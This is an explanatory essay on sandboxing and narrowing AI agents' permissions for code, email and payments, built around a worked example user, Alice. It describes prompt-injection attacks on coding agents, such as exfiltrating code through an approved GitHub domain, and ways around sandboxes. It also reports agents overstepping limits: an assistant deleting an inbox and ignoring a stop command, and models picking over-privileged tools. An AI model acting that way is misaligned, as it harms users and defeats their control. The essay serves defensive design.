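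NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends running agents in virtual machines or in Kata containers, which each run in their own small virtual machine. It places gVisor, which handles system calls in a separate program before they reach the host, between ordinary containers and virtual machines in strength of isolation. Virtual machines take extra time and memory, but NVIDIA notes that the delay is often modest compared with the wait for the model.

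### A policy for a coding agent

Suppose Alice wants an agent to work on the code for her online shop, and sets four rules:

- Its commands may write only in the project folder.
- They may read the project and the system's programs, but not her SSH keys, her browser profiles or the rest of her home directory.
- They may use the network only through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved sites.
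- They may not become root.

A mount namespace can enforce both file rules. For the network rule, the sandbox gets a network namespace with no outside connection and one channel to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each site's name. Bubblewrap also sets a flag that stops programs in the sandbox from gaining privileges when they start, so sudo can't run a command as root even in the five minutes after Alice types her password.

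In Codex, Alice could write most of this policy as a permission profile, a feature still in beta:

```
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "deny"
":slash_tmp" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
"github.com" = "allow"
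```

The profile extends a built-in one that makes the project folder writable. It denies access to everything else on the disk except the files that common tools need to run, and it blocks the temporary folders that the built-in profile leaves writable. The last two lines allow connections to GitHub and a source of JavaScript packages. These lines matter because, as OpenAI's *Permissions* explains, a profile with the network enabled and no rules about sites has full network access.

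### Four attacks on the policy

Now suppose that instructions hidden in a package's documentation hijack the agent.

| Attack | Result | Layer that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Alice's home folder | Fails outside the project | Mount namespace |
| Copy her SSH keys | Fails | Mount namespace |
| Install a program that starts whenever she logs in | Fails outside the project | Mount namespace |
| Send the shop's code to GitHub | Succeeds | None |

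The mount namespace stops three of the four, so a mistake in setting it up could let all three through. Running the agent under a separate account would give Alice a second barrier in each case.

**Deleting files.** The attacker can still delete the project, since the agent needs write access to it. Codex keeps the project's Git history folder read-only by default, so Alice could restore everything she had committed, but the agent needs her approval to commit. Claude Code lets the agent commit freely and protects only Git's configuration and the scripts that Git runs automatically, so Alice would need a copy of the history somewhere else to restore the project.

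**Stealing keys.** Even if the sandbox hides Alice's key files, a command that can reach ssh-agent can still use her unlocked keys, although this policy would let it connect only to GitHub. Commands may also inherit environment variables that contain API keys. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires.

**Installing a persistent program.** The agent can't change the files that run when Alice logs in, because they are outside the project. But the project contains test scripts, build steps and editor settings, which she may later run outside the sandbox with all her authority. OpenAI warns users to treat changes to such files as sensitive. A sandbox can make some of them read-only, but not the test scripts if the agent has to write tests. Alice then has to read the changes or run the tests in the sandbox too.

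An attacker who hijacks the agent could make it send the code to the attacker's own GitHub account. The agent must be able to read the code, Alice has approved GitHub, and anyone can open an account there. The proxy sees the name of the site, but encryption hides which account receives the code. Anthropic cites github.com as too broad for this reason, and adds that some techniques can use an approved name to reach a different server.

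A proxy that understands Git can close much of this gap. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox never contains the user's GitHub credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a proxy outside the sandbox checks which repository and branch the agent is trying to change, and only then attaches the real token. The proxy plays the same role as the monitor in OpenSSH's privilege separation.

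### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

The table compares the sandboxes on a Linux computer, according to the companies' documentation from June to October 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on first use | Off | On |
| Commands can write to | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | Asks before each new site | Off |
| If the sandbox can't start | Runs commands without it | Tries another method, and refuses limits it can't enforce |
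| Outside the sandbox | File and web tools, tool servers, and scripts that run on certain events | Tool servers, app connections, and browser or screen control |

Neither default matches Alice's policy, because both let commands read files outside the project. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders, and that the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block. In Codex, the read-only file system Vaughan describes also includes the user's home directory unless the user denies access to it.

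When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it wrote that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal SSH keys. With the default settings, that protection depends on the network limits, which don't cover everything the agent does. A sandboxed command can print a key into the agent's conversation. Claude Code's web tool runs outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, so the list of sites approved for commands doesn't restrict it. Alice can block reading outside the project with one setting, but that setting also only partly covers tools outside the sandbox.

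To put those tools behind the same boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or its own sandbox. That container or sandbox must then give Claude Code access to the files, sites and login it needs.

Claude Code can also hide a credential from commands that need it. The command gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential when the request goes to an approved site. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Hiding the credential keeps an attacker from copying it, but someone who controls the agent can still send requests that use it.

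Codex works differently when it runs on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase with network access installs the software a project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts with the network off unless the user has allowed it.

### How users weaken the sandbox

Both products let users turn off the protection. Codex has a full-access mode with no sandbox and an option, nicknamed "yolo", that also removes approval requests. Turning on network access with the ordinary settings lets the agent reach all sites unless the user also turns on a proxy.

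The exceptions to Claude Code's sandbox are easier to overlook. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The permission mode determines whether the user has to approve the retry, and in one mode nobody has to. Approving all commands that begin with a certain word also approves retrying them outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns off these retries, and another setting stops Claude Code from starting when the sandbox isn't available.

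Users can also list commands that always run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker is a common candidate because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. But if Claude can edit the file containing Docker's instructions, a hijacked agent can add its own, and Docker will run them with Alice's full access.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything the user can, that is close to having no sandbox.

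OpenAI now requires the sandbox for its own staff and approves a short list of sites in advance (OpenAI, 2026). Users can approve an action once or for the whole session. NVIDIA advises against remembering approvals because an attacker can exploit one that the user gave for a harmless reason. However, users who follow that advice get more approval requests.

### Fewer approval requests

A sandbox can reduce permission prompts because an agent doesn't need approval for actions that can't affect anything outside the project. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure measures convenience, and the company didn't publish how many harmful actions users approved with and without the sandbox.

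In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The sandbox didn't necessarily cut approval requests by 92.8%, because Codex might have allowed many of the 9,280 actions without one.

OpenAI then had a second agent review the 720 requests. It approved 713 and rejected seven, and Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases, which left three for the user. OpenAI bases its claim that Codex stops about 200 times less often on this result. The reviewer is a model, so it can miss attacks. In synthetic tests, it rejected 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection that would have run outside code, stolen secrets or uploaded data, and 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far without an attacker's involvement. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the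 reviewer and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### An experiment with and without a sandbox

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what a sandbox adds. Jing wrote 313 test cases and compared eight designs, from an agent whose commands run unchecked to one with several layers of control. In the full design, one part proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. A third part carries out the action if it is allowed, and a fourth reviews the records. None of these decisions depends on a model's assessment of the action.

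The test cases included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 dangerous operations disguised to evade the checks. Five of the disguised commands couldn't have run on any system, so the attack success rate covers the other 117. The remaining cases tested broken components and tampering after approval.

| Design | Disguised attacks permitted | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
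|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Rules about the text of commands | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| All checks, no sandbox | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| All checks and a sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The last two designs differ only in the operating-system sandbox, which reduced successful disguised attacks from 36 to nine. It helped much less with openly dangerous operations, reducing the number permitted from 22 to 17. A request for approval counts as permission in these figures, assuming that an agent might approve its own requests. Fewer attacks would probably succeed if an attentive person gave the approvals.

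Jing calculated the 7.7% from a model of how the sandbox behaves, then ran part of the test on the real sandbox. Of the 66 attacks that gave a usable result, five had an effect (7.6%). The two figures are close partly by luck, because the five attacks that worked weren't the five the model had predicted. Three of them deleted files inside the project, where the agent was allowed to delete files, and leftover files made another hard to interpret. Only one clearly crossed the boundary, by deleting a file outside the project.

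Comparing runs with the real sandbox on and off gives stronger evidence. In 88 pairs of runs, the sandbox stopped 45 attacks that ran when it was off, and no attack ran only when it was on.

The drawback was that the sandbox blocked six of the 54 tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 22%. The policy gate had allowed all six, and the sandbox blocked them because its list of writable folders was different. Matching the lists would probably avoid some of these refusals.

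The test cases are largely for Windows, and Jing ran them on a single Windows 11 computer. Many use Windows commands or the several ways Windows can refer to the same file, so the percentages don't predict how well bubblewrap or Landlock would do. But the reason the sandbox helped should also apply on Linux. The operating system can check which file a running program tries to open, whereas a check on the text of a command has to recognize every way of writing it.

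A sandbox doesn't check whether the program that runs is the one somebody approved. In the tampering cases, an attacker changed a file or an approval after the gate had made its decision. Checking a file's exact contents again just before running it raised the share of blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%, and adding the sandbox made no further difference.

Jing also gave three models a written instruction to ask before doing anything dangerous, and had them judge 59 disguised attacks. By the same count, attacks succeeded in 53 cases with Claude Opus 5, 56 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and all 59 with GPT-6 Astra. These figures overstate the danger, because a model that correctly asked for permission also counted as having failed. The models' inconsistency is a clearer problem. Even with settings meant to minimize randomness, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases.

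### How sandboxes fail

A sandbox can fail because it is misconfigured, because it shares something with the outside, or because the software that enforces it has a flaw.

OpenClaw's developers patched flaws in its sandbox in April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 security advisories about the agent from late January to mid-April. Of these, 39 concerned the boundary of its Docker container, including two critical flaws and 14 of high severity. OpenClaw didn't enforce the isolation itself, so the sandbox's strength depended on the container's settings. The agent's own tool calls supplied some of those settings, such as which host folders the container could use. An attacker who steered the agent could therefore try to weaken the sandbox from inside.

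The total is weak evidence of whether OpenClaw was less secure than similar products, because advisories describe flaws rather than attacks and an unusual number of researchers studied OpenClaw. But Suwansathit and colleagues also found 77 advisories about the filter that decides which commands OpenClaw may run. Many of these flaws arose because the filter tried to identify a command from its text, which supports Jing's finding with evidence from another system.

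Claude Code and Codex both try to keep an agent from changing its own limits by making their configuration folders read-only to commands in the sandbox. NVIDIA goes further and recommends that only the user edit such files, by hand, with no option to approve a change the agent proposes.

Separate ChatGPT containers were able to exchange data through a shared internal service, which a boundary around each container doesn't prevent. Two agents on Alice's laptop could do the same if both can write to the same temporary folder, as Codex's default settings allow. An injected instruction in one agent's project could make that agent leave a file there for the other to read, which is a good reason for the two lines in her profile that close those folders.

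Configuration mistakes can be more serious than any of these flaws. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet.

Kernel flaws such as Copy Fail, which let any user become root, threaten even a well-configured sandbox. A seccomp filter sometimes blocks the system call an attack needs, but nobody can write a filter for every unknown flaw. A coding agent also needs many system calls to compile and test programs, so the filter has to allow them. Prompt updates protect Alice only from flaws that developers have already found.

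A virtual machine would give her better protection against the unknown ones. She would have to share only the project folder with it, since an attacker inside could read anything else she shared. Even then, the attacker could still send the shop's code out through GitHub. She should also avoid keeping the same virtual machine for years, because old projects, downloaded programs and saved credentials accumulate in it, and one hijacked task could expose them all. NVIDIA recommends deleting and rebuilding such environments on a schedule, such as weekly.

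## Limiting what an agent may do with email and money

Even a perfect sandbox would do little to protect Alice's mailbox if her assistant holds a token that lets it delete mail. Someone who hijacks the assistant can empty the mailbox without touching a file outside the sandbox. An agent can also delete mail against its user's wishes with no attacker involved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

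The title of the essay *Sandboxes Won't Save You From OpenClaw* puts the objection bluntly. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A sandbox limits what a program can do on the computer where it runs and which sites it can contact.
2. An assistant that manages mail must be able to contact the mail service, and must hold a token that the service accepts.
3. The mail service judges each request by the token. It can't tell whether the program is in a sandbox, or whose text led to the request.
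4. A hijacked assistant can therefore do everything the token allows, however strong the sandbox is.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it shows only that a sandbox isn't enough. The sandbox still keeps the attacker away from Alice's SSH keys and browser cookies, and its network limits make it harder to copy the token to another computer. The second premise is also open to challenge, because an assistant can manage mail with a token that allows only some of what Alice can do, and it doesn't have to hold the token itself.

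### Narrower access to email

Most email tasks require at least read access. A read-only token prevents an attacker from deleting messages or writing to Alice's colleagues, but it still exposes everything in the mailbox, including password reset links. It also stops the assistant from filing or answering messages.

Letting the assistant write drafts that Alice sends herself would be a good compromise, but every Gmail permission that allows writing drafts also allows sending. An assistant described as only writing drafts may therefore hold a token that can send mail, and nothing except its own software stops it from doing so.

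A separate email account for the assistant is a cruder limit that doesn't depend on Google's list of permissions. Alice could automatically forward her suppliers' invoices to it. An attacker who took over the assistant would see only those invoices, because everything else, including password reset links for her other accounts, would stay in her own mailbox. But the assistant couldn't search her old mail, and its replies would come from an unfamiliar address.

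Short-lived tokens help against a thief who doesn't also have the refresh token, but a hijacked assistant can forward a mailbox in minutes. Permission to use an account also tends to outlast the need for it. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most services end an app's access only after six months without use, and a few never end it.

### A broker that holds the key

A broker is a small program that holds the token and makes requests on the agent's behalf. To save a draft, for example, the agent sends a request to the broker, which checks it and then calls Gmail. Because the broker has no function for sending mail, the agent can't send any, even though the token would allow it. The agent never receives the token, so it can't leak it.

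OAuthHub works this way for ordinary apps. It runs on the user's phone or as a browser extension and holds the permission to access accounts such as Google Calendar. An app's developer declares which data the app needs and when. The hub fetches the data, filters it on the user's device and passes on only what the user has agreed to share.

Li and colleagues studied 62 apps to find out whether such a device would be available often enough. Seven needed data only at installation, 36 when the user did something, and 19 at scheduled times, though scheduled access could usually wait until the device was on. In a wider search, fewer than 3% of apps needed access at unpredictable times. An assistant that answers urgent mail overnight would be one of those apps, so its broker would have to run on a computer that stays on.

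The design assumes that the user's device is trustworthy, which is a problem if a hijacked agent runs on the same laptop. Alice would need to run the broker under another account or on another machine, and the sandbox then helps keep the agent separate from the broker. The broker must also accept only a narrow set of requests, as OpenSSH's monitor does.

### Paying with a one-time card

Payments are easier to limit than email because the user can cap the amount an agent spends. The simplest way is to give the agent its own small account. VentureBeat describes one such service, Skyfire, where users load money for an agent and set a spending limit in advance. A hijacked agent can waste that money but can't access the rest of the user's savings.

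The payment company Stripe instead asks the customer to approve each purchase. Its Link wallet, as described in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, works like this:

1. The agent finds an item and sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and an explanation of the purchase.
2. The customer approves or declines it on Link's website or phone app.
3. After approval, the agent receives a card number that works for one purchase and enters it on the shop's payment page. It never receives the customer's real card number.

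The agent needs a new approval to raise the amount. Link says approval requires a passkey, fingerprint or face scan, and that disconnecting an agent cancels its unused cards. A hijacked agent therefore can't spend anything without the customer's approval.

The agent can try to trick the customer into approving a purchase, because it writes the explanation that the customer reads. It could describe a book while preparing to buy a gift card for the same price. Link tells customers that they approve only the amount, and that they are responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them. Hill says in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe can also restrict a card to one seller, which would help against a fake shop but not against the wrong item from a real one. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and skip some approvals. That would be more convenient,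 but customers would then depend on the limit to contain losses from purchases they hadn't approved individually.

The same wallet can also give an agent access to the customer's connected financial accounts, according to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*. A customer who only wants the agent to shop has no reason to grant this access, which would show an attacker much more than one purchase.

Some payment credentials have built-in limits. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The agent sets these limits, so they protect more against a dishonest seller or a thief who copies the token than against a hijacked agent. Mastercard and Visa also issue tokens for agents, limited to what the customer intended to buy, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*.

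### Signing the limits in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, also covers purchases made while the customer is away. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to pay the electricity bill by card each month.

1. The assistant drafts a mandate, which is a list of limits. This one allows one payment a month to the electricity company, of at most €120, for twelve months.
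2. An app shows Alice the limits and signs the mandate after she approves it, for instance with her fingerprint. The mandate names the assistant's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies it can't use it without that key.
3. When a bill is due, the electricity company signs a statement of what it is charging. The assistant signs a payment for exactly that bill and sends it with the mandate.
4. The company that provides Alice's card details checks the payment against her limits before it releases a payment token. The electricity company and its payment processor carry out checks of their own.

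AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the approval app to work without a language model and all checks to run in ordinary code. If an injected email tells the assistant to pay a swindler, the payment fails because the swindler isn't on the list of approved payees. A hijacked assistant could spend at most €1,440 under this mandate, and all of it would go to Alice's electricity company.

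A mandate to buy a coffee machine from any of ten shops for up to €200 gives less protection, because a hijacked assistant could choose a poor or overpriced machine. It could also try to use the mandate at several shops at once. AP2 makes a part of the agent's own software that the model doesn't control responsible for preventing this. Card providers may reject overlapping payments, but the protocol doesn't require them to. If the model could use the signing key directly, a hijacked assistant might buy five machines with a €200 mandate before anyone noticed.

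A developer could also set a limit a hundred times too high by confusing the units. The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, and its example of a total budget is 1000.00. Real-time bank transfers are listed as a planned addition to AP2, so Alice couldn't yet rely on it for invoices she pays by transfer.

### Why narrow permissions are rare

These limits work only if somebody sets them narrowly. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation. Their system, which checks tool calls against fixed rules outside the model, blocked every attack in their benchmarks. But they acknowledge that the minimum is often unknown in advance, so somebody has to write rules that approximate it.

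Online services often don't offer a permission as narrow as an app needs. Li and colleagues installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and compared the permissions each one requested with what its description suggested it needed. They judged that 50 apps (81%) asked for too much. In a typical case, a feature that collects flight bookings from confirmation emails has to request access to the entire mailbox because Gmail offers no narrower permission that would work.

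The 81% is the researchers' judgment about a varied selection of apps, not an estimate for all apps. Two of them labeled each app independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They couldn't read the source code, so some apps may have needed the extra access for features that their descriptions left out.

Add-ons can instruct an agent to do too much even when the account permissions are reasonable. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills from public marketplaces. One skill, "deep-work", is supposed to record periods of concentrated work and chart them. It also instructs the agent to collect network settings and the user's command history and send them out, and to send the report to someone on Telegram.

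Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. Their software flagged 8,328 skills with actions that seemed not to fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generated plausible user requests and ran each flagged skill with the suspicious action removed. An action counted as excessive if the request hadn't authorized it or the task still worked without it. The tests confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 skills, about 10% of those kept.

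That count includes skills from careless developers as well as malicious ones. It also depends heavily on the accuracy of the software, which had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 94.5% on a test set of 200 skills, half of them over-privileged. Harmless skills make up a much larger share of the marketplaces than of the test set, so false alarms matter more there. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, those errors would account for about 3,000 of the 6,590.

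Wu and colleagues also changed skills so that an excessive action ran only when the user's task required it. This removed 89% of the cases they had triggered, and every legitimate task they tested still worked.

The model can also choose more power than it needs. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models requests involving email, online shopping and files. In the first test, with 600 requests, a model chose one skill from a list of 20. In the second, with 1,543 requests, it received a skill and chose tools to carry it out. Narrow and broad options could often do the same job, but the broad ones usually needed less information from the model. The models didn't see the privilege levels, and nobody told them to use the least powerful option.

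Agents chose a skill that was too powerful, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, and the range for tools was 45.2% to 66.6%. The rate reached 92% when a broader option looked more convenient. None of the requests came from an attacker, so the results undermine Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them.

The benchmark reports a combined success rate of only 6.4% to 14.3% for the two stages. Those figures match the product of each model's rates of exactly correct answers in the two tests, so they also count choosing too little power as a failure. If those choices aren't counted as failures, the same multiplication gives about 34% instead of 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest combined rate, but that is still poor. The models only selected skills and tools and didn't carry out the tasks, and they might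 have done better if told to use the narrowest option.

Alice can remove tools the assistant doesn't need, so she doesn't have to rely on the model not to misuse them. If the broker has no function for deleting mail, the assistant can't delete any, even when that seems convenient. But she then has to change the broker whenever she wants help with a new kind of task.

### Approval has a failure rate too

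When nobody can say in advance what an agent should be allowed to do, designers often have it ask the user. In August 2026, Yan tested how well people without a software background handle such requests. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

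One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
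| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved a request to read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Approved a request to post about the trip publicly | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing the user needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

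The approval rates in the last column partly reflect selection, since the most cautious people had chosen "never" and didn't receive a request. But selection doesn't explain the whole difference. Among all 35 participants, including those whose rules decided for them, 19 (54%) let the assistant read private messages, compared with 35% of those who approved every action.

Yan added 19 people to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The difference between the rules group and the group with a model reviewer wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had no real money or mail at stake and might have been more careful with their own. On the other hand, every request described the action accurately, and a hijacked agent that writes its own explanation, as in Link's wallet, could be more persuasive.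 People in all three groups felt firmly in control, so Alice's confidence in her own setup would be a poor guide to how well it protected her.

The study took about 11 minutes per person, too short to show approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Yan cites earlier research suggesting that repeated requests become less effective. In OpenAI's Codex sample, the reviewing agent approved about 99% of requests. A person answering them would have learned that "yes" is almost always right, and so would have been poorly prepared to notice the exceptions.

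Yan suggests that the system use a person's repeated answers to propose narrower rules. If Alice keeps approving messages to her accountant, the system could offer to allow those without asking but still ask about new recipients. For actions that can be undone, it could wait a few seconds before acting so she can cancel. Alice would then get fewer requests, and those would be more likely to deserve her attention.

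Asking Alice to approve payments on her phone makes her approval harder to forge, but doesn't make her read the request more carefully. The phone should show the amount and recipient exactly as the bank received them, because a summary written by the agent could be false.

### The laptop assistant with these limits

Alice's original assistant had full permissions for her Gmail, her logged-in browser and passwordless sudo. Suppose she now runs it in a sandbox under a separate account and splits it into two agents. The mail agent can contact only the model provider and a broker on another machine. The shopping agent can use the web but can't access her mail. Link's wallet isn't available to accounts created in Europe, so she uses single-use cards from her bank.

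| Limit | What it prevents | What Alice gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The broker can read mail and save drafts, but not send or delete | Messages sent in her name without her involvement, and deleted warnings | Replies and tidying while she is busy |
| The broker returns only the last 90 days of mail | Theft of older messages | Answers about old conversations |
| The broker withholds login codes and reset links | Most account takeovers through her mailbox | Help with logging in |
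| The mail agent has no web access | Sending stolen mail to an attacker's site | Shopping based on her email, unless she copies the details |
| The shopping agent's browser is logged out of her accounts | Use of her bank and shop sessions | Help with bank statements and past orders |
| Each card is limited to €100, and she approves it on her phone | Larger payments, and any payment she refuses | Purchases while she is asleep, and anything expensive |

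An attacker who hijacks one of these agents can still do some harm:

- The mail agent can put the attacker's account number in a draft to one of Alice's customers. If she sends it without checking, the customer pays the attacker.
- It can add an outside address to a draft and quote private messages below the reply.
- It can leave a bank's fraud warning out of a summary, or report the wrong amount for an invoice.
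- The shopping agent can recommend a fake shop and ask for a card to pay it.

Most of these attacks now succeed only if Alice makes a mistake, so they are less likely to work. But she has to read every draft before she sends it, which uses up some of the time the assistant saved. If she starts sending drafts unread, the limit on sending no longer protects her.

The broker's filter will also miss some messages, because services word their emails differently. If Alice has 60 accounts that accept an emailed reset link and the filter fails for 2% of them, about one account is exposed. The attacker would still have to get the link out of the mail agent, which is harder because the agent has no web access. The broker is now the most valuable target, since its token covers the whole mailbox. But it can be a short program, and it doesn't need a language model that an email could manipulate.

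The spending limit can also make an attack unprofitable. In the earlier example, each email cost the attacker €0.01 and 0.1% of emails succeeded, so the attacker needs an average of €10 from each hijacked agent to pay for the emails. In Yan's study, about a third of the people asked to approve every action accepted the unrequested lounge pass. If people approved one fraudulent payment at the same rate, a €100 limit would still bring the attacker about €33 per hijacked agent. A €25 limit would bring in about €8, too little to cover the emails, but Alice would have to buy the coffee machine herself.
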